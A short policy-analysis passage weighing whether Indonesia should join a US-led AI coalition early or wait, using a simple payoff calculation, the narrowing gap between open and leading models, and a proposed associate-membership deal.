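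Rapid AI progress could also make waiting a mistake. If members used their models to build better ones, their lead might grow while Indonesia waited. Suppose access is worth 30 a year to countries that join at the start but only 10 to those that join later. Joining at once gives 0.6 × 30 − 9 = 9, which is more than 6. Joining later gives 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, even if Washington proves very reliable. On these assumptions, Indonesia should accept a risk it would otherwise be right to refuse.

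AI progress could equally favour waiting to join, if the best open models keep up with the leading models. RUSI notes that the gap has narrowed sharply, with some open models approaching the leaders on tests of hacking skill. Jakarta can monitor that gap, and as long as Indonesian companies can download something nearly as good within months, early access is convenient but not essential. The case for waiting would weaken quickly if the gap started to widen or the coalition announced a deadline for joining as a founder.

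Indonesia could join early as an associate and negotiate the right to become a full member later at a price fixed in advance. Associate status would give it restricted access and a closer view of how Washington treats its partners. The founders might resist, because a fixed price would let Indonesia share in their success without having taken the early risk. They would be more likely to agree if Indonesia offered something they wanted soon in return, such as a secure data-centre site with power already connected.
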